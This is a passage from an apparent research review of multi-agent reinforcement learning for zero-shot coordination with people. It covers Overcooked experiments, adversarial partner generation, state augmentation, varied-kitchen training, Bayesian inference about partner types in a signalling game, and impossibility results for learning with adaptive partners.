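An adversary that minimises the score would choose the partner in the corner, from which the cooperator can learn little. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the tomato cook, because that partner scores much higher with a copy of itself than with the cooperator. Once the cooperator has learned to score 75 with the tomato cook, that partner's regret falls to 5 and the adversary switches to the onion cook.

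Regret alone does not prevent sabotage. A partner with a secret handshake, of the kind that CoMeDi's objective discourages, could score 100 with its copy and 0 with the cooperator, for a regret of 100. GOAT prevents this by letting the adversary choose only z, which a frozen decoder turns into actions. The decoder was trained on games in which agents were trying to cooperate, so it has had no examples of a handshake followed by sabotage, and it cannot learn one during the search because its weights are fixed. Chaudhary and colleagues also penalise the adversary for straying from the usual range of z and set hard limits on its choices, since a decoder may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

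The frozen decoder can still produce useless partners. An adversary trained to minimise the score found partners that stood in a corner, and the cooperator trained with them did clearly worse with a human proxy than one trained with regret. The method therefore needs both the frozen decoder, to rule out sabotage, and regret, to steer the search away from incompetent partners.

Using the partner's score with its copy can also miss partners with whom the cooperator could do better. A partner that only serves soup earns nothing with a copy of itself, because neither of them cooks. If it scores 50 with the cooperator, its regret is −50 and the adversary does not select it, even if a better cooperator could score 100 with it. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring regret against the score of the best response to the partner, which here gives 100 − 50 = 50.

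ROTATE also deals with sabotage without a generative model. It trains new partners to maximise regret plus λ times the score they earn with their best response. If possible scores range from 0 to 100, a partner that maximises this sum must score at least 100λ/(λ + 1) with its best response, or 80 when λ is 4. But the partner could meet this bound by cooperating only in situations that its best response reaches and sabotaging the game everywhere else. ROTATE therefore applies the same objective from every situation that comes up in training. This keeps the partners competent but does not push them to resemble people.

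GOAT is related to GAMMA, but its decoder learned from a maximum-entropy population, not from recordings of people. Its search finds gaps in the cooperator's skills within that population's range of styles, and people may play in ways outside that range.

### GOAT with 40 people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people on Prolific. Each person played six rounds, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. Those five were each trained by a different method: Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, the maximum-entropy method, GAMMA with a maximum-entropy population, and practice with a behaviour-cloned partner. The study used the same two kitchens as the GAMMA study.

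In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did no better than GAMMA (p = .35) or the maximum-entropy agent (p = 1.0). The researchers think all three were close to the best possible score there. In the GAMMA study, however, adding human data had raised the score in the same kitchen from 81 to 91, so there may have been room for improvement.

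These p-values have the same defect as those in the GAMMA study, but it is more extreme here. The comparison with CoMeDi in the harder kitchen has p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which no realistic difference between two sets of 40 games could produce. The 38% lead is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from few games in one kitchen.

GOAT's ratings were less favourable than its scores. People found it more adaptive in the harder kitchen than in the easier one, and about as frustrating as the other agents. The study also left out the best agent from the GAMMA study, which used human recordings, so it did not test whether adversarial search can replace human data.

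### Whether human recordings are worth the cost

The best argument for human data is that people occupy a small part of the enormous space of possible partners, and a few recordings of human play can show where that part is. The GAMMA study gives the most direct estimate of the benefit, because two of its agents started from the same maximum-entropy population and only one also used human games. The human games added 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. Part of that gain may have come from retraining the decoder rather than the choice of partners, and the smaller difference is within the margin of error.

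Whether building a population from human play works can depend on how much data there is. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi from a website where enthusiasts follow a shared set of conventions, and released 1,858 of them. They measured how well different agents scored, out of a possible 25, when playing with human proxies built from the full collection.

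| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned agent | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Agent trained with a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with a clone | Full collection | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning, a method that keeps agents from developing private conventions, beat the agent trained with a clone built from the small dataset but lost to the one trained with a clone built from the full dataset. The full-data agent had an advantage, since its practice partner and the test proxies learned from the same games. Even so, human data evidently helped when there was enough of it. Few tasks have 100,000 recorded games, however, and the GAMMA study collected 38 for its new kitchen.

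Without further training, clones can fail badly. Clones of the full Hanabi collection scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with their own copies, and in about 70% of three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning, penalizing departures from the original clone's choices. The improved versions scored zero in fewer than 1% of games, though they were slightly worse at predicting what people would do. A clone's failures in new situations can therefore be fixed, at least in a game where the researchers know the reward.

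A person who learns is harder to model. In the GAMMA study, where about half of the participants were new to Overcooked, scores rose as people played more rounds. A partner from the GAMMA model keeps the same z for a whole game and, like a clone, does not learn as it plays. Recordings of people playing together also do not show how they would adjust to an agent with unfamiliar habits.

Researchers have also kept improving agents trained without human data. Zhang and colleagues trained a cooperator with 18 frozen partners, made from six training runs and their checkpoints, in many different generated kitchens. In tests with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not seen in training, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the maximum-entropy method. Participants also rated it the most adaptive. But the comparison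 did not include GAMMA, GOAT or any agent trained on human recordings.

Human data can help even where agents can do well without it, especially if people have to choose between equally good options. The clone-trained agent did well in the kitchen with two recipes, and the full-data agent did well in a card game full of conventions. Simulated training can prepare an agent for either option, but the agent cannot learn from it which one people usually choose.

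## Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions: what makes self-play agents fail

An agent can fail with a new partner even if their conventions do not clash, because the partner may lead it into situations it never saw in training. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their 2019 results, but *OvercookedV2* concludes that it explains most of the trouble self-play agents have cooperating with one another in the original game.

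A population could help an agent by showing it other conventions or just by leading it into more situations. The difference matters because an agent needs some way to tell which partner it has if it must follow different conventions with different partners, but not if it only lacks experience.

The OvercookedV2 researchers first saw the problem while playing with the 2019 agents. In Cramped Room, they left plates on several counters, and the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. Incompatible conventions can't easily explain this, because either chef can do every job in that kitchen, so the agents could have kept making soup alone.

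### The button game

A small game shows how agents can fail with strangers even when they don't need a shared convention. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Both players gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't.

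Alice can press any button, because an even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered one always means a dog. A Bob who has learned this rule can play perfectly with any Alice. But if Alice settles on button 3 during self-play, Bob only ever sees bulbs 6 and 7. When he meets an Alice from another run who presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and he hasn't learned what to guess.

The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, and each pair succeeded together but failed with partners from other pairs. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He scored perfectly with every Alice, without knowing which buttons she preferred. A population of self-play Alices would also have helped, but only to the extent that its members pressed different buttons. Ten Alices, each choosing one of ten buttons at random, would cover between six and seven buttons on average.

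If the bulb instead showed only which button Alice had pressed, she would have to use the buttons as a code, and codes from separate runs would clash. Seeing more bulbs would not be enough for Bob, because the same bulb could mean a cat from one Alice and a dog from another. In cross-play, both versions would produce a large gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, so the gap alone doesn't show that conventions are to blame.

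### Starting from other agents' games

To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, the researchers changed where self-play games begin. Their method, state augmentation, works on ten policies with different random seeds:

1. Pair the policies with one another and record some games, without any learning.
2. Save every tenth state of those games, including where the chefs are, what they hold, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
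3. Train each policy by self-play, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Discard the saved states and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

The method never trains two different policies together. Suppose two chefs, controlled by policies from different training runs, meet head-on in Coordination Ring, each holding an onion, and the method saves that moment. A policy may later start a game from there, but a copy of itself controls the other chef. It can learn how to get past the other chef, but it gets no practice with the policy that helped cause the blockage. The agents also had no memory, so they could not learn about a partner during a game.

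The table gives the average scores with and without state augmentation. Both sets of agents trained for the same number of steps.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
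| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with, probably because they offer few high-scoring ways to play. In Forced Coordination, some ordinary pairs had averaged less than one soup per game, and state augmentation nearly closed the gap. This makes sense if the problem was something like an onion left on an unexpected counter, which the agent can see and only has to learn to pick up from there.

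The other two layouts support a weaker conclusion. Cross-play scores more than doubled in both, and no pair still failed completely, but 60% of the original gap remained in Coordination Ring and 42% in Counter Circuit. These are the layouts where the chefs can go round in either direction, so conflicting conventions may well account for some of the remaining gap. Differences in skill may also contribute, since a few of the augmented agents in Coordination Ring found a more efficient strategy that scored around 300 in self-play. "OvercookedV2" attributes the gap largely to poor state coverage, which is fair for Forced Coordination but leaves more than half the gap in Coordination Ring unexplained.

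The test was also lenient, because the partners were the same ten policies whose games had supplied the starting states. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its test partners had helped create. Sharing one pool of states may even have made the policies more alike. If most of the saved chefs were facing clockwise, for example, a policy that preferred to go anticlockwise would often have started its games partway round in the wrong direction. A stricter test would pair the augmented agents with policies that had contributed nothing to the pool.

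The size of the original gap depends on how researchers train the agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found self-play gaps of 190 in Forced Coordination and 66 in Cramped Room, compared with 61 and 2 in the table above. The agents in both studies did about equally well in self-play. The OvercookedV2 researchers gave their agents a bonus for acting unpredictably that was four times as large as Kang and colleagues' bonus, which fits the diagnosis because an agent that acts less predictably in training sees more states. But the bonus may not be the reason, because the networks also differed and Kang and colleagues' agents had a memory.

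### One partner and many kitchens

Another way to widen an agent's experience is to change the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use, and that self-play might then work better. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this idea. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains one agent by self-play in a new kitchen each game. For kitchens m₁ to m_M, the agent C maximises

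(1/M) × [J(C, C; m₁) + J(C, C; m₂) + … + J(C, C; m_M)].

Training with a frozen population pairs the agent with different partners in one kitchen, whereas here the agent always plays with a copy of itself and the kitchen changes.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a two-player game on a small grid. The players start on opposite sides and have to stand on two different green squares, which are equally far from both of them. They lose a point every step and earn 3 for every step with both squares occupied. A player that always goes to the upper square does well with a partner that always goes to the lower one, but self-play agents from different runs often choose the same square.

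The agent trained with varied positions scored 0.931 out of a maximum of 1 with partners from other runs, even though its training excluded this arrangement. A player that responds perfectly needs three steps to reach its square and so scores 0.955 in a 100-step game. Fictitious Co-Play did better than self-play in the original arrangement but failed when the squares moved. If the squares and players start in random places, a habit such as "go up" is of little use, and the agent has to look at where its partner is heading.

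For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five standard layouts, removes everything else, and puts onions, plates, pots and serving counters in random places. It keeps at least one of each within reach so that every kitchen is solvable. It also rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. If the objects land exactly where they are in a standard layout, the program tries again. The agent was therefore tested in standard layouts it had not seen before, although it had trained in kitchens with the same wall shapes.

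Every method trained for 3 billion steps, with six seeds each. In cross-play on the five standard layouts, the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents scored higher on average than agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, even though those agents had trained on these layouts. They also scored higher than agents trained with E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), a form of self-play in which the partner acts at random part of the time and an extra network predicts the partner's actions. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero on 100 newly generated kitchens, but this is weaker evidence because they had each trained in only one kitchen.

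Cross-play scores can mislead if every run of a method learns the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different methods, and the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents did about as well with them as population-trained agents did. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always went clockwise and another always went counterclockwise, so the two struggled together. A Cross-Environment Cooperation agent could play with both. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter, and used more of the kitchen than the self-play agents, which tended to follow one fixed route.

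Kang and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison using Jha and colleagues' code for Cross-Environment Cooperation. Each cell of the table gives the self-play score first and the cross-play score second.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 103 / 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 159 / 166 |
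| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 224 / 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 128 / 140 |

Varied kitchens clearly helped, since the agents scored higher in cross-play than ordinary self-play agents in all four layouts. But they beat Fictitious Co-Play only in Coordination Ring, and only slightly, despite training for 100 times as many steps as its cooperator. It is therefore uncertain whether varied kitchens work better than varied partners, at least in a kitchen that the population-trained agent already knows. A small gap is also not enough. In the table, the gap for Counter Circuit fell from 126 to 30, but mostly because the agents scored much lower with their own copies.

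Whether training on many kitchens works depends on which kitchens are used. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) tested methods that design training kitchens automatically, and only one combination of method and network generalised even partially to new kitchens made by people. Jha and colleagues point out that this study did not exclude kitchens where the task is impossible, from which an agent learns nothing.

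### Results with people

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play short games with each agent in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < .001), although it had never trained in either kitchen. It scored lower than the E3T agent, which had trained there.

Participants nevertheless rated Cross-Environment Cooperation the most adaptive, most enjoyable and least frustrating method. It also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to keep out of its partner's way because doing so helps in almost any kitchen. They add that yielding to a person who plays badly can lower the score, which might explain why the agent's ratings were better than its results.

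An agent does not need to know anything about a particular person to step aside for them. These results therefore fit the view that much of what people like in a partner is a general habit, which an agent can learn from a copy of itself. But the agent also had a memory, so the results do not establish that it was only following such a habit. When the researchers removed the memory, training failed in Overcooked, and the agent could not reach a positive score in the game with green squares. The agent may have used its memory to track what its partner was doing, or the memory may just have made learning easier.

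The agents trained with state augmentation had no memory, so they are better evidence that wider experience can help without a model of the partner. Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about agents trained on varied kitchens. The researchers could not read a partner's level of training from these agents' memory, though they could from the memory of their own cooperator, which had also trained with a frozen population.

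### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Training in varied kitchens can only break habits that depend on the kitchen's layout. "Carry the onion to the top pot" is useless if the next kitchen has its pot at the bottom, but "go clockwise" works in any kitchen with a loop. One agent can settle on clockwise and another on counterclockwise, and training in more kitchens will not change either habit.

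Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a foraging game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. The goals move from game to game, but a rule such as "meet at the one further left" always works between copies of the same agent. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation coped well with new goal positions but did worse with partners from other training runs. When both the positions and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had trained with varied positions and a frozen population. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied environments alone did not stop the agents from forming conventions.

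The same problem may appear in Jha and colleagues' own results. They added two pink squares to the game with green squares, so that the players could score by occupying either pair. This doubled the number of equally good solutions from two to four, and the cross-play score of the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents fell from 0.931 to 0.404. These agents still did better than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251.

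Zhang and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently members of a population act in the same situations. Eight agents trained on many kitchens averaged 0.299 over the five standard layouts, compared with 0.309 for eight agents trained separately on each layout. The gap was larger in Coordination Ring, 0.245 against 0.384, so training on varied kitchens may have removed some of the arbitrary habits there. The measure also counts harmless differences, such as two routes to the same pot, so it can't show how many of these habits would cause trouble.

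Varying both the kitchen and the partner therefore seems sensible, but it makes training harder. When Jha and colleagues combined their method with the partly random partners of E3T, its cross-play score on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that the agent needed a larger network and more training. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by adding the task of predicting the next state, and cross-play scores dropped when they removed that task.

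*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varies both the partner and the kitchen by choosing the pairs that give the lowest scores. The partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent, and a path-finding program checks each of the 6,000 kitchens. When paired with a human proxy in five unfamiliar kitchens, the agent did better than one trained by self-play on random kitchens.

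### How far wider experience goes

These experiments suggest that training with frozen populations works partly by exposing an agent to a wider range of situations. The untrained and half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play put onions on unusual counters, block doorways and leave finished soup in the pot. An agent trained with them should be less likely to fail when a new partner does something unusual, even if it never infers what type of partner it has.

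Random behaviour alone doesn't seem to provide the right experience, however. Kang and colleagues train partners that lose reward whenever they come near a chosen state, such as a chef standing at one corner of the counter. Each partner then has to find another way to finish the job. The cooperator practises with many of these penalised partners as well as with copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, this cooperator scored 168 in cross-play. Without the penalised partners it scored 38, although its remaining partner still took random actions and it still predicted what that partner would do. With the penalised partners but without the prediction, it scored 142.

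A few random steps rarely take an agent far from its usual route, whereas a partner with a purpose can lead it into a series of unfamiliar situations. But partners that take different routes may also follow different conventions, so this experiment can't show whether unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions cause the failures. The cooperator also did best with people in all five standard layouts, in a test with 40 participants.

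State augmentation has had no such test with people, who differ far more than ten runs of one algorithm do. "OvercookedV2" acknowledges that partners with varied skills and strategies pose a harder problem. In its new kitchens, which were designed to require real coordination, state augmentation still leaves large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores. Knott and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea, diverse starting states, and it did not raise average reward even with simulated partners.

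Agents that do better in cross-play also don't always do better with people. In Jha and colleagues' study, Cross-Environment Cooperation beat E3T in cross-play across the five standard layouts, but E3T scored higher in the two layouts they tested with people. Zhang and colleagues trained a cooperator with both varied kitchens and frozen partners, and it scored significantly higher with people than an agent trained on varied kitchens alone. Their cooperator also learned to predict the next state, so the partners may not account for all of the improvement.

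## A signalling game: what the best response to a population has to infer

An agent whose partners follow conflicting conventions has to find out which partner it is dealing with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a small game in which the partners use different codes.

The game has 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and either sends Bob one of four letters, A to D, or passes. Bob then guesses the number or passes. The pair gains 1 point if he guesses right, loses 1 if he guesses wrong, and scores 0 if he passes. Bob then sees the number. A pair trained by self-play settles on a private code. One Alice might send A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another might swap B and C. No single rule lets Bob understand every Alice, as one did in the button game.

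### What memory is worth

The best possible scores are easy to work out if we assume that Alice always sends a letter, that the four numbers are equally likely, and that the 24 possible codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) are equally likely.

Suppose Bob has no memory and sees a C. C stands for each number in 6 of the 24 codes, so any guess is right a quarter of the time and earns 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 on average. He should therefore always pass, which earns 0 over the whole game. More generally, if a fraction p of the partners use C to mean 3, always guessing 3 earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per C. A fixed guess beats passing only if more than half of the partners share that meaning.

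If Bob remembers the numbers he has seen, he can guess correctly whenever a letter repeats. When a new letter comes up, his chances depend on how many other letters he already knows.

| Letters Bob knows | Codes still possible | Chance of guessing a new letter | Average points from guessing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1/4 | −1/2 | Pass |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 | −1/3 | Pass |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | Either |
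| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Guess |

A Bob who doesn't know the code at the start earns nothing on average the first time he sees each of the first three letters, and 1 point in each remaining round, so he averages about 16 − 3 = 13 points. The exact average is slightly higher, because fewer than three letters come up in about one game in 11,000. A Bob who knows the code from the start earns 16, about 3 points more than one who has to work it out. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes the general point that a policy trained for a whole population may earn less with a given partner than a policy specialised for that partner, because it has to adapt during the game.

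Memory helps more when the partners differ more. The next table compares three populations. In the middle one, half of the Alices use the code A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, D = 4, and the other half swap the meanings of B and C.

| Population | Bob without memory | Bob with memory | Bob who knows the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Two codes that differ in B and C | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| All 24 codes | 0 | 13 | 16 |

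With two codes, a Bob without memory can still guess A and D correctly, which gives him 8 points on average. A Bob with memory knows the whole code once he has seen which number a B or C stands for.

### A belief about the partner

The same reasoning applies to any population of frozen partners. The agent gets a random partner and doesn't know which one. Even if it can see the whole kitchen, it cannot see its partner's policy, so the task is partially observed. The agent can summarise what it has learned in a belief, b(k), which is the probability that its partner is P_k. At the start of a game, b(k) is simply that partner's share of the population. When the partner takes an action a after a history of play h, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

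b′(k) = b(k) × P_k(a | h) / [b(1) × P₁(a | h) + … + b(K) × P_K(a | h)],

where P_k(a | h) is the probability that partner k would have taken that action.

Suppose seven of ten people in the corridor keep right and three keep left. Before stepping, 80% of those who keep left lean left, and so do 10% of those who keep right. If the agent sees someone lean left, the probability that this person keeps left rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.77, so the agent should now keep left too.

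A letter on its own doesn't change Bob's belief about the code, because every code uses each letter a quarter of the time. Once he also sees the number, he can rule out every code that doesn't pair the two, which is why the number of possible codes in the first table falls from 24 to 6, then 2, then 1.

Researchers have long built agents that work this way explicitly. They give the agent a list of possible partners, called types, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes Bayesian updating as the dominant way to infer which type the agent has met. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses an algorithm that plans using the probability it assigns to each type. For each available action, it averages the future reward over the types, weighted by these probabilities, and accounts for how the action would change them later.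 It may therefore choose an action partly to learn which type its partner is.

Bob never has to do this, because he sees the number even when he passes. If he saw it only after guessing, he would learn nothing by passing. If he then guessed at every new letter, he would lose an average of 1/2 point on the first and 1/3 on the second, and break even on average on the third, but he would still score about 12.2 over the game. If he instead avoided every guess with a negative average, he would never guess at all and would score 0.

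A trained agent can keep track of such a belief without a component for it. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that when a network with memory trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution, its memory comes to hold the statistics a Bayesian would use. Training with a random partner in each game is a case of this, where each partner is a task.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on ten prediction tasks and four games in which the agent had to discover the payouts of two slot machines. In the games where each machine either pays or doesn't, a perfect player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. The trained networks performed almost exactly as well as perfect players, and the researchers could translate between the networks' memory and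 the perfect player's statistics. But the memory of untrained networks often matched those statistics about as well, so the match in behaviour is the better evidence. The tasks were very simple and involved no partners, so the results show that ordinary training can produce Bayesian behaviour, but not that it does so in Overcooked.

### When the belief is useless

The belief is useless if one policy, C*, is best for every partner, meaning that for every k, no policy can achieve more than J(C*, P_k) with P_k. The agent should then use C* whatever the probabilities of the partners. The button game is an example.

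The policy C* must also not depend on the partner's earlier actions, or it may contain the belief implicitly. Suppose Alice sent three different letters in unscored practice rounds before the signalling game, and Bob saw the number that went with each. A single policy would then earn 16 with every Alice, but only by storing her code.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) gives a way to count the kinds of partner an agent has to tell apart. It groups partners that share a best response. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without one. Two chefs who take different routes but need the same help belong to one group, so the agent gains nothing by distinguishing them. The signalling game needs 24 responses for partners who use a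 fixed code, however many Alices there are, while the button game needs only one.

Rahman and colleagues use this to generate training partners. They train each partner together with a response to it, and require the partner to do better with that response than with any other partner's, by at least a small margin. Each new partner should then need a different response than the others do.

What an agent needs to know about its partner also depends on what it can do with the information. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) inferred a partner's speed at different jobs from an agent's memory. Their inferences were much less accurate when the agent could not influence which job the partner did.

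### Recognising a partner and learning a new one

Bob can do well with many Alices either by recognising which of his training codes Alice is using or by learning her code from scratch. Suppose he trains with the two codes that differ only in B and C. He earns 15 if he assumes that Alice uses one of them, but 13 if he assumes nothing and learns each letter as it comes up, so training with these two codes favours recognition.

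He then meets an Alice whose code is A = 2, B = 1, C = 4, D = 3.

| | With the two training codes | With the third code |
|---|---|---|
| Bob who chooses between the two known codes | 15 | −16 |
| Bob who learns any code | 13 | 13 |

The first number Bob sees rules out both known codes. Bayes' rule then gives an undefined result, because it divides zero by zero. If he has to pick one of the two codes anyway and keeps guessing, he is wrong in every round. He could limit his losses by passing once neither code fits, but he would still earn nothing.

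This third code is one of the worst for him of the 22 he did not train with, but the others are bad too. Even if he used, from the first round, whichever known code agreed better with Alice's, he would average −5.8 over the 22 and wouldn't make a profit with any of them.

Methods that rely on a list of types have the same limitation. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), beliefs can often identify the partner after a few observations, provided that the true type or a sufficiently similar one is on the list. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become correct if the partner's type is on the list, the agent starts by giving every type some probability, and the partner never changes type. The last condition matters with people. If Alice switches codes halfway through, Bob may rule out both her old code and her new one, and have no candidates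 left. Albrecht and colleagues also consider a rule that adds the evidence for each type instead of multiplying it, so that one failed prediction does not rule a type out permanently. That rule can recognise some partners who change, but it can also settle on the wrong probabilities for a partner who never does.

Some systems are built to recognise which known team and task they face. *RecBayes* (2025) describes an earlier design in which the agent has a library with one best response for each known combination of team and task, and uses its belief about which combination it faces to choose what to do. This can work quickly when the team is in the library, but the agent has no response prepared for a team that needs a different one.

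With all 24 codes in the population, recognising Alice's code is the same as learning it, since every possible code is on Bob's list. But if training runs settle on codes at random, it takes about 91 Alices on average to include every code. Bob might not need them all, because after training with enough codes, a network may learn a general rule, such as "remember what each letter meant last time", more easily than it could memorise every code. In Charakorn and colleagues' lever game, the network learned the habits of new partners during play, which suggests that this can happen.

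### A trained Bob that became a static generalist

These calculations concern the best possible response to a population, which training may not find. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested this by training Bobs with different-sized pools of Alices and then pairing them with new Alices. The Alices came from the maximum-entropy method. The paper compared a single Bob trained with the whole pool to a method that infers what Alice is doing and chooses among specialist Bobs. It also tested a Bob picked at random from the pool and, as an upper limit, the Bob that had trained with the new Alice.

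With a small pool, the single Bob did about as well as the method that chose among specialists. As the pool grew, he did worse than that method and became a static generalist, playing the same way with every Alice. The researchers show the scores only in a chart.

An ideal best response would have gained from the larger pool. A Bob who trains with one Alice learns only her code, and averages −8 with an Alice whose code is chosen at random. A perfect Bob trained with all 24 codes averages 13 with any of them. So if Bob can remember earlier rounds, a static generalist does not maximize the population objective. The researchers do not report whether the single Bob had a memory. If he had none, passing was the best he could do with a large and varied pool, and the result shows only that he could not adapt without one.

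The researchers' explanation is that training gets stuck on a static policy, and the game's scoring makes this plausible. A Bob who always passes scores 0. To do better, he has to both store the numbers he sees and use them when he guesses. If his memory gives him the right number only 40% of the time, each guess loses 0.2 points on average, so training will discourage him from guessing. Using his memory raises his score only when it is right more than half the time. A pool with few codes gives him an easier start, because he can already gain points from letters that most of the Alices use in the same way.

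A bigger or more varied population can therefore make adapting both more valuable and harder to learn. How much this matters outside the signalling game is less certain. In Overcooked, the researchers' single best response improved as they increased the pool from 5 partners to 75, though less than their selection method did.

### Partners who also adapt

So far, each Alice has kept her code whatever Bob does. But people adapt to their partners, which makes it much harder to say what an agent can learn. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning method can cooperate reliably with every partner who adapts.

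An adaptive partner can defeat a learner by never forgiving a mistake. Suppose one partner cooperates only as long as the learner plays "left", another only as long as the learner plays "right", and each stops cooperating for good after one wrong move. The learner can't tell them apart before its first move, so whichever move it starts with will permanently end cooperation with one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek rule out such partners by assuming that the partner is "open-ended", which means that whatever has happened so far, the learner can still get the full long-run benefit of an action by sticking to it from now on.

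Even this forgiving partner can defeat any learner. The proof uses a game in which both players choose one of N actions in every round, forever, and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The learner knows these payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek compare its average reward per round with what it would have earned by always playing the best single action. For any learning method, they construct an open-ended partner with whom the learner falls short by at least

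½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the shortfall is close to 0.32 or more. With very many actions, the guaranteed shortfall approaches 0.5.

The partner's strategy depends on how the learner explores:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. A learner that settled on something else keeps earning 1/N and never finds out what it missed.
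- If the learner never stops switching, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each action and plays at random for longer than that. It would then start to match, but the learner has nearly always moved on.

For a learner that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two strategies.

The result shows that every learner has some partner with whom it fails, but not that any one partner defeats every learner. The partner has to know the learning method in advance, and its strategy may be uncomputable if the learner might either settle or keep switching. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. The proof is not evidence that people behave like this in a kitchen, but it does show that guaranteeing cooperation requires assumptions about how the partner adapts, beyond its willingness to forgive.

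A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary partners. Suppose the partner chooses whatever would have worked best against the learner's past behaviour as a whole, a rule known as fictitious play. If the learner has played "left" for 100 rounds, it must play "right" for more than 100 before the partner follows. A learner that tries "right" for 50 rounds will see no benefit and may wrongly conclude that the partner can't change.

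Sensible partners are not enough to ensure cooperation. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider a population whose members adapt rationally and cooperate well with one another. The players may have different, private payoffs. A newcomer can still fail, because the members may begin each game with a sequence of moves that works like a password. The newcomer can learn to cooperate if it has recordings of the members playing together. It imitates them for the opening rounds, which reveals enough about the partner's preferences, and then commits to a strategy that gives the partner a good outcome when the partner makes its best reply.

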